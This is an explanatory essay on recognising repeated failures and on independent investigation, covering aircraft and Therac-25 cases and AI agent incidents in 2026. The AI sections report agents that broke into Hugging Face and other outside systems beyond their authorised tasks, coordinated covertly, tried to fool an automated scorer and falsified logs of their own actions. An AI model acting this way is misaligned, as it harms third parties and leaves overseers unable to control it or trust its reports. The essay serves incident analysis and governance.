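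One remedy is to describe the pattern after the first accident and count only what happens next. The FAA's December estimate can be tested this way because the agency made it between the two crashes. The agency estimated 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, or one per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. In the 19 weeks between the crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387, for a total of roughly 113 aircraft-years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another such crash in that time was only about 1.2%, or about 2.4% if the fleet averaged half its full size over the 30 years.

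The second crash was therefore evidence against the estimate as well as against the aircraft. The weakest part of the estimate was probably its assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react in time. If the true figure had been one in three, and the risk had risen in proportion, the chance of another crash that winter would have been about 32%. The House committee considered the FAA's assumption far too favourable because one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator.

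Exposure, meaning how much use a product has had, is also easy to get wrong. In the table, uncertainty about the number of MAX flights alone changes the answer about twelvefold. A crash rate also looks worst immediately after a second crash. In March 2019, the Gazette reported an estimate that the MAX had crashed about 14 times as often per flight as the 737 series as a whole, with a warning that the MAX's short time in service made comparisons difficult. The average may also include the crashes being compared with it. To70's count of eight fatal accidents in 2019 included the Ethiopian crash.

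The last mistake is to overlook a shared cause outside the design. Both Comet captains had come to jets from propeller aircraft and had the same handbook instructions for takeoff. Poor training could have explained both accidents, based on the crash evidence alone. The investigator has to look for cases without the suspected outside cause, such as a crew trained differently, and see whether the failure still occurs.

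### How the evidence stays scattered

Operators can have similar accidents for years without finding out about each other. Often only the manufacturer receives all their complaints, and it may tell each operator that theirs is the only case, as the maker of the Therac-25 did. Operators who believe this have little reason to doubt a finding that they were at fault.

The first occurrence may also go uncounted because it happens in a simulator. In late 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond in four seconds. The House committee found that Boeing recorded the event in at least six internal documents, but found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers. If they had been told, the Lion Air crash would have been the second case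 they knew of.

Missing information also makes mild cases hard to recognise. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS could report a strange nose-down movement but could not identify the system behind it. On more than 80% of MAX aircraft, a software error had disabled an alert meant to warn the crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 but did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

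A partial remedy can hide a pattern too. Boeing's bulletin dealt with the pilots' response and left the software unchanged. If the bulletin had worked most of the time, MCAS would have kept activating by mistake, and the few crews who failed to stop it would have looked more at fault because Boeing had warned them.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers acted on outside computer systems without their operators' permission. In July, Anthropic disclosed the incidents mentioned earlier, in which models under test reached real organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes two more cases. An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Google's Gemini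 hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, including the 20 visa applications. Hoefer reports that in another, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

These cases satisfy part of the consensus test, because models from three competing developers went beyond the limits of their tasks. But "acted on an outside system" is a broad category that observers chose after the events. Hacking a company and submitting a form on a public website need different skills and may have different causes. A narrower pattern would be an agent finding its intended route blocked and completing the task on a real system instead. The visa applications fit that description. An investigator could now adopt it as the definition and count only new cases.

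Misconfiguration is the main rival explanation, and the main one Anthropic gave for the July incidents. The visa applications also began with a broken practice page. A faulty test environment explains less well why a model would send a tip to the police, unless the test involved contacting them and someone had connected it to the real service.

Some cases could also look alike because they shared a contractor. Both the Gemini breaches and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during tests that involved an outside organisation. If one firm had built both test environments, a single careless connection could have exposed both developers' models, and the resemblance would be weak evidence about either model. An investigator should find out who built each environment before treating the cases as independent. The visa applications would still need a separate explanation, because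 the model found the live form itself.

Similar failures in rival companies' models could also come from a shared training method. If only one company's model behaves badly in a given set-up, that company's training may well be the cause. The set-up seems more likely to be at fault when every company's model behaves badly, but developers may all reward their agents for finishing tasks, which could produce the same defect in each model. Separating these explanations would require testing models trained with different rewards in the same set-up.

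The calculation used for the 737 MAX can't yet be applied to these incidents because outsiders don't know how many times agents have attempted comparable tasks. Five incidents in 10,000 attempts would be alarming, but five in a billion might reflect rare accidents of configuration.

The series so far shows that agents from several developers can exceed their limits, but not that training gave any of them a harmful objective. Repetition was more informative with GPT-4o, but users' complaints still linked the problem only to the update. The explanation that reward signals were involved came from OpenAI's own records.

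### Identical copies and short-lived versions

An AI defect can recur much faster than an aircraft defect, because a developer may run millions of copies of one model. A model that gives a particular harmful answer once in every 100,000 conversations would give it about 100 times a day if it had 10 million conversations a day. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in almost two years of service, with nearly 400 aircraft in use by the end of that period.

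Those 100 answers would be good evidence of a fault in the model, because they would come from conversations with different people about different things. Repetition within a single set-up is much weaker evidence. The 20 visa applications may all have followed from the same broken page and the same instructions. If so, they are more like one pilot making the same mistake 20 times than 20 pilots each making it once. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a database should record one incident or many when a failure recurs or one model harms many people. When testing a verdict, it makes sense to count separate users, tasks and set-ups, and to ignore the number of copies.

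Frequent replacement, by contrast, makes repeated accidents harder to recognize. Airlines fly the same model for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months, often before complaints about it have accumulated. Detection can also be slow. The model sent the false police tip in July, and Anthropic found it in late September. If a model is in use for only three months, a delay that long covers most of that period.

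Suppose six users report the same harm over a year in which the developer releases four versions. Each version might have no more than two reports, and the developer can answer each complaint by pointing out that the user had an old version. Combining all the versions can be just as misleading. AirlineRatings observes that to passengers "a 737 is a 737", although the generations differ greatly. Boeing built more than 7,000 of the previous generation, so an accident rate for all 737s would have largely hidden the MAX's own rate.

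It makes sense to combine the versions that share the suspected cause. If the complaint is that a chatbot makes false promises because training rewarded it for satisfying customers, the relevant versions are those trained with that reward, whatever their names. Users usually can't find out which versions those are, but the developer can, and a regulator could require the developer to record what changed between releases.

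### Who collects the reports

Someone has to gather reports from different users and companies before anyone can see a pattern. Developers' automated monitoring will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems open to users and victims as well as companies, and counts near misses as incidents.

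Public databases already collect some reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept reports from anyone, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that searches the news media. These databases can help people find others with a similar complaint, but they depend heavily on what has become public. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database has several classification schemes but has not applied any of them to all its entries, which makes it harder to search for incidents with the same cause.

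#### Duties in the United States

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
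- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The threshold is high. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack did not meet it. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met it. The fourth category is the most relevant to AI objectives because it can apply before anyone is hurt, but it covers only deception of the developer, so a chatbot that deceives its users would not qualify under it.

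New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, so reports will arrive sooner but there won't be many more of them.

No federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must disclose them immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. The voluntary federal practices published the same month also provide channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The task force's demand covers more kinds of incident than SB 53 does, but the consequences of ignoring it are less clear.

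#### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A separate rule, Article 73, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

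These categories are wider than California's and could include a chatbot that contributed to a user's death. But an incident counts only if an AI system led to the harm, directly or indirectly. A developer who believes the user caused the harm may therefore decide there is nothing to report, and the case would then be missing from the records that could be used to check whether the developer was right.

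Near misses are also outside the definition. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack, but Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to, since the attack didn't obviously cause any of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

#### Sharing between companies

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share some information through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is limited to national security and public safety, and there is little public detail on how the companies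 use it. It might help one laboratory recognise a failure that another has already seen, but it would not help a user with an ordinary complaint, who cannot see what the companies share.

#### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
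3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test *safe harbour* arrangements, which offer some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

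The first two would do the most to reveal repetition. Much of the 2026 series happened during testing and injured nobody, so current thresholds exclude it. Tracing would help outsiders recognise that a case is part of a series, since a police department that receives a false tip has no obvious reason to suspect an AI model.

Delays in disclosure also matter, because another organisation with the same problem might meanwhile investigate its own staff or systems without knowing about the earlier case. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

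The safe harbour proposal has to balance candid reporting against a blamed user's access to evidence. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone suing the company. Developers may write less if they expect their reports to be used in court. Yet keeping reports secret could deprive a blamed user of the best evidence of earlier cases. Reducing penalties for prompt reporting would harm that user less than secrecy, particularly if the regulator published enough about each incident for others to see that theirs was similar.

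Even with all seven changes, the system would mainly collect dramatic events, such as break-ins and escapes from test environments. The harm that a flattering or falsely reassuring chatbot does to one person at a time may never look like an incident to the developer. To find a pattern in that harm, someone outside the company would need to compare complaints that the developer had closed as misuse, with the model version and type of request recorded for each.

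## Investigators who do not answer to the maker

An outsider who wanted to compare a developer's closed complaints would have to get them from the developer, which could refuse. Anyone investigating a crash or a fatal overdose faces the same obstacle. An investigation is independent to the extent that investigators can demand evidence, choose what to examine, understand the machine without relying on its maker, and publish their conclusions without the maker's approval.

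Many investigators have only some of these freedoms. The police can seize an infusion pump but may have nobody who can read its software. A university engineer can do that but has no power to take the pump. A consultant working for the maker may have the skill and the access but no right to publish.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB is the usual model for an independent investigator. Congress created it in 1967 alongside the Department of Transportation, and cut its remaining ties to the department in 1974 with a law stating that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The FAA belongs to the department and certifies aircraft designs, so an investigator who blames a certified design is also criticising the FAA.

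The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. The board decides what to examine, can subpoena records and witnesses, and publishes its own reports. It can't fine anyone or order a change to a design, and federal law keeps its conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages.

The NTSB has only a few hundred staff and cannot keep specialists in every aircraft, ship and pipeline, so it invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as *parties*. After an airliner crash, these usually include the manufacturer, the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. The rules exclude lawyers, insurers and anyone claiming damages. The parties' engineers help to collect the facts in groups led by an NTSB investigator, and each party may submit its own view of the cause. The board's staff write the analysis, and its members vote on it.

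The maker therefore helps to investigate its own product. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that reviewed the board in 1999, warned that parties facing large lawsuits had a conflict of interest, and urged the board to use more outside expertise. The arrangement is defensible mainly because the board can subpoena what a party withholds and reach a conclusion the party opposes.

### The Boeing 737 rudder

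On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled to the right and dived into the ground while approaching Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. In December 1992 the NTSB reported that it could not determine the cause. The two explanations it considered most likely were a fault in the controls that turn or roll the aircraft and an unusually violent gust from the nearby mountains.

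On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, another 737, flew through the turbulent wake of another airliner near Pittsburgh. It rolled left and dived, killing all 132 people on board. The aircraft's movements suggested that the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right, had turned as far as it could. But neither aircraft's flight recorder measured the position of the rudder or of the pedals that control it, so investigators could not tell directly from the recordings whether a pilot had pushed a pedal.

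Boeing argued that nobody had shown a fault in the rudder, and that a pilot startled by the turbulence might have pressed the left pedal and held it down. The pilots' union, which was also a party to the investigation, blamed the rudder system.

On 9 June 1996, an Eastwind Airlines 737 carrying 53 people suddenly swung and rolled to the right near Richmond, Virginia. The captain pressed the opposite pedal, which felt stiffer than usual, and eventually regained control. This time the crew survived, so investigators could interview the pilots and examine an intact aircraft. Tests later that year showed that a jam in the rudder's hydraulic valve could make the rudder move in the opposite direction to the pedal. A Boeing engineer noticed the reversal in the test data, which is a good reason to include the maker's staff in investigations.

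In March 1999, four and a half years after the Pittsburgh crash, the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command because of such a jam. It found that the crew could not have been expected to diagnose the fault and work out a recovery in the time they had. In 2001 it revised its Colorado Springs report to give a similar cause.

The board could say only "most likely" because the valve recovered near Pittsburgh had no marks that proved a jam. It relied on tests showing that a jam need not leave any, and on simulations in which a rudder reversal fitted all three flights. Boeing's theory was also an inference, but it required a pilot to hold the wrong pedal down throughout the dive, and it did not easily explain what the Eastwind captain had felt. The FAA had ordered airlines to fit new valves in 1997, before there was a final answer, and in 2002 it ordered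 a redesigned rudder control system for the whole fleet.

The board's "undetermined" finding of 1992 left no verdict against the Colorado Springs crew for a later inquiry to overturn. The board could return to the case when better evidence arrived, though the finding probably looked like a failure at the time.

### Mount Erebus and the Mull of Kintyre

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, reported in 1980 that the probable cause was the captain's decision to keep flying low towards an area of poor visibility when the crew were unsure of their position.

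In 1981 a royal commission under a judge, Peter Mahon, reached the opposite conclusion. The airline had briefed the pilots on a route over the flat ice of McMurdo Sound. Hours before departure, airline staff changed the coordinates in the navigation system, which sent the aircraft towards the volcano. Cloud above and snow below made the slope look like level ice. Mahon held that the dominant cause was the mistake of the officials who changed the route without telling the pilots.

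Chippindale also knew about the changed coordinates, so the two men differed mainly over how much weight to give them. Chippindale's office was part of the Ministry of Transport, which also regulated the state-owned airline. Mahon could question the airline's witnesses in public hearings. Appeal judges found that Mahon had accused airline staff of a conspiracy without giving them a fair chance to answer, but they did not overturn his finding on the cause. His and Chippindale's conclusions both stood for decades. In 2019 the prime minister apologised to the families on behalf of the government. Neither inquiry found a defect in the DC-10.

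In the second case, the investigators were colleagues of the pilots who were blamed. On 2 June 1994, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Chinook helicopter flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. It carried no flight recorder. An RAF board of inquiry could not be certain of the cause and did not find the pilots negligent, but two senior officers who reviewed its report declared both grossly negligent. RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever".

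Critics pointed to the software that controlled the engines. The Ministry of Defence's own test centre had suspended its flights of this new version of the Chinook because of doubts about the software. A Scottish inquiry could not establish the cause, and committees of both Houses of Parliament concluded that the finding of negligence was unjustified. The ministry kept the finding until 2011, when a review under a retired judge, Lord Philip, recommended setting it aside because the evidence had never met the RAF's standard of proof. The defence secretary agreed and apologised to the families.

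The pilots' families won on the burden of proof, although nobody had shown that the software caused the crash. Anyone whom an inquiry blames on weak evidence can make the same argument, but it doesn't protect the next person to use the machine, because any defect is still there.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The nearest AI equivalent so far is an inquiry into OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour.

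OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Their findings appeared on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

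The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. OpenAI did not know that many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, nobody could reach the string through the specified flaw.

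Agents found a way to leave messages for one another, starting on 8 July. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls its highly persistent internal model (HPIM). Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

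Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues to how to fool an automated scorer. The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected such a scorer to check how each of them had obtained its string. Early press accounts assumed that the motive was to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to generate them within hours of setting up the message board. OpenAI was not checking how the strings were obtained. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

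The corrected motive is less well supported than the message counts. The investigators used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several labels. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

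There is better evidence that the agents had recognised the limits of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase quickly joined in. One refused because it judged the activity malicious. In all the records, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did.

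Agents also falsified records of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators studied, the log shows a command or result that differs from what happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they were targeting the automated scorer rather than human readers. This is still a serious problem for an investigator because the system under investigation altered the logs itself, whereas the invented infusion pump's log was misleading because of a bad keypad.

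### What OpenAI let the investigators see

OpenAI initially offered two days on its premises. The investigators received about 80 selected transcripts at first and some 200 more before they left. They wrote a draft saying they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, making six days in all. A check between the second and third visits showed that their transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones and brought coverage to a little over 90%.

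They discovered the falsified records only on that last visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have omitted one of its most important findings, and its writers would not have known.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, which OpenAI says began in May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how they collaborated and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed. That was a fair question, and the impossible tasks clearly did contribute. But the agreement left out three questions that METR had earlier said an investigation should cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents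 would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

The investigators therefore did not trace the behaviour to training, which was outside their mandate. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used HPIM, citing intellectual property. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions, but the investigators could not pursue this.

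OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement. It limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing with them on how to describe the omission. They stated that it had not.

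The investigators had only six days, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They acknowledged that the model made mistakes they did not notice for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

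### The argument over independence

*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". It noted that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The investigators could not ask why nobody had acted on that warning, because their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own inquiry.

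Other critics objected to the word "independent". OpenAI chose the scope, supplied the evidence, could cut the text and would decide whether to invite the same people again. OpenAI paid no fee but provided computing credits worth roughly $400,000 for the analysis.

Wijk and colleagues answered part of this objection in a footnote, writing that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and said this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims and considered OpenAI's openness a strong precedent.

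There is little reason to doubt the report's claims, since they embarrass OpenAI and the report explains at length where each one might be wrong. Dependence on OpenAI is more likely to have affected which questions were asked. Boeing could not have told the NTSB to study the pilots' reactions but not the design of the rudder valve, whereas OpenAI was able to impose roughly that kind of restriction.

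### An objective defect or a failure of containment

The argument was about whether to blame the agents, the people who had set up the test, or the way OpenAI had trained its models. Nobody accused a user of causing the attack.

Many critics regarded it as a failure of containment. The agents communicated through a shared system that was not designed to keep its users apart. By 26 June, agents had gained full control of it and were using it to leave messages. After heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy on 6 July. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks.

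*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) describes the attack as a foreseeable governance failure that followed from OpenAI's own choices. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) objects to talk of agents "going rogue" because it treats their autonomy as the cause and hides the conditions that OpenAI created. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it.

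Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also rejected the word "rogue". But Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her mentioning both the limits of isolated test environments and "faulty reward functions", which give rise to defects in an AI's objective.

Several findings support that reading. Agents with many different tasks worked towards the same unintended result, a passing score they had not earned. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for most of them, because they continued after recognising that the attack was outside their task. Lack of ability is also a poor explanation, because they were able to break into a well-defended company.

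However, some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to run experiments that would help the others. An agent trained only to maximise its own score should not do that, so either training had taught these agents something else, or their situation on the message board had changed their behaviour.

The sample is also skewed towards agents that used the message board, because OpenAI searched for them when selecting most of the transcripts. It provides little evidence about agents that never used the board. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and a third had impossible tasks. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board were in that third, they would make up only about 18% of it. The other 82% might have given up honestly, cheated alone or never found the board. Each possibility would suggest something different about what training had produced.

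Containment and training could both have failed. Poor isolation explains only how the agents reached their target, as with the live connection in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI is at fault either way, because it built the test and trained the models, but the two failures need different remedies. If training produced the behaviour, better isolation would hide it until an agent worked somewhere with weaker barriers.

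### The access that METR asked for

In July, before its staff went to OpenAI, METR set out what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's summary includes *ablation tests*, which retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The table compares METR's list with what the investigators had in August.

| Access that METR wanted | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
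|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| Ablation tests | None, because training was out of scope |

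The investigators had better records of what had happened than evidence about why. OpenAI said that HPIM was unavailable even to its own researchers, so nobody outside OpenAI could test whether it still cheated when given a solvable task or a way to report an impossible one. The full investigation that METR described could take weeks or months rather than six days.

The attack suggests that investigators also need logs stored where the agents under investigation cannot alter them, and the right to select records themselves. They also need a way to analyse the records without relying on a model from the same family as those agents.

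Voluntary access may improve. Singh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI also supports a provision for mandatory independent verification in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI. An evaluator already working inside the company when something went wrong would not have to wait to be invited. But a promise of access does not specify who chooses the questions, and the company can withdraw it.

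### Who could compel the evidence

Several authorities that can legally demand evidence are already looking into the Hugging Face attack. Nguyen and colleagues list a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, among others. California's attorney general has served a subpoena. But a law enforcement agency normally tries to decide whether someone broke the law. It can close a case with a settlement, keep its evidence confidential and never explain why the machine behaved as it did.

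The NTSB can investigate an AI system that drives a vehicle. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. But it named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. No US body has equivalent authority over chatbots or coding agents.

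Two bills would create a board to investigate cyber incidents. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026, as ExecutiveGov reported. On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* summarise the second bill.

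| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Position in government | Independent federal body with five members | A board inside CISA |
| Evidence | Power to issue subpoenas | Rules on access to information; neither summary mentions subpoenas |
| Subject matter | Major cyber incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI |
| Starting an investigation | The board would investigate major incidents | A majority of the board must vote for it, using published criteria |
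| Publication | Public reports with findings and recommendations | Recommendations to prevent a recurrence |
| Enforcement | None | None, and its reviews could not assign liability |

Markey's design is closer to the NTSB. A board inside CISA would be independent of AI developers but not of the agency, which helped write the voluntary practices for AI incidents and might have to judge whether they had worked. Congress faced much the same problem with the Department of Transportation in 1974. A legal foundation matters too. The government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 without subpoena power, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025.

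Researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, have also proposed a federal investigator modeled on the NTSB. The proposal, which is not a bill, would give the investigator power to compel evidence. The researchers point out in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) that the only outside examination of the Hugging Face attack took place with OpenAI's consent.

At the start of December 2026, no public report showed that either bill had advanced beyond its introduction. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and their subpoenas, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). That may help Markey. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports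 that the form of any AI oversight is still unclear, and that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Committees could demand OpenAI's records in the meantime, but they have no permanent staff of accident investigators.

The bills' scope is a greater problem for someone a developer has blamed. Both focus on cyber incidents, which would include another attack like the Hugging Face one but probably not a death after months of conversation with a chatbot. A different bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not require reports of incidents that occur in structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). It therefore might not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

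A new board would also have to decide who may take part. It would need the developer's engineers, as the NTSB needed Boeing's. In the 737 investigation, the pilots' union had its own technical staff and could answer the claim that a pilot had pressed the wrong pedal. People who use chatbots have no such organisation, and the NTSB's rules would bar a family suing the developer. Unless the law assigned someone to represent users, the developer might be the only participant offering an account of what the user had done.

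## Reproducing the failure and examining the machine

Someone who can make a machine fail on demand does not have to rely on anyone's account of what the user did. If an engineer can get 55 from the infusion pump by holding down a key, the nurse's tiredness, training and honesty cannot explain the result, because the nurse was not there. The maker can repeat the experiment on another pump, and the engineer can change one thing at a time, such as how long the key is held, to find out which changes matter.

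The experiment shows that the pump can turn 5 into 55, but not that it did so on the night the patient died. To connect the two, an investigator has to compare the details. If the reproduced failure leaves the same log entry as the one from that night, and the nurse remembers pressing the key once, the connection is fairly strong.

Failing to reproduce a fault proves much less than reproducing it. A failed attempt is evidence only about the conditions tested, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often they were tested. After a Therac-25 fatally injured a patient, the manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing wrong. It later injured another patient.

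### The Therac-25 and its maker's denials

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours in two ways. In electron mode, magnets spread a beam of electrons to a safe strength. In X-ray mode, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, which produced X-rays that reached deeper tissue. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to keep the beam off if something was out of place. AECL relied largely on software to do this in the Therac-25.

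Hospitals installed 11 Therac-25 machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. No official accident investigation took place, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*. Leveson and Turner pieced together the best account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from letters, sworn testimony and US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files.

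Nobody formally ruled that an operator had caused an overdose. AECL insisted that the machine could not have caused one, so hospitals looked for causes in the patients and the wiring. The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire the electron beam without spreading it, AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not.

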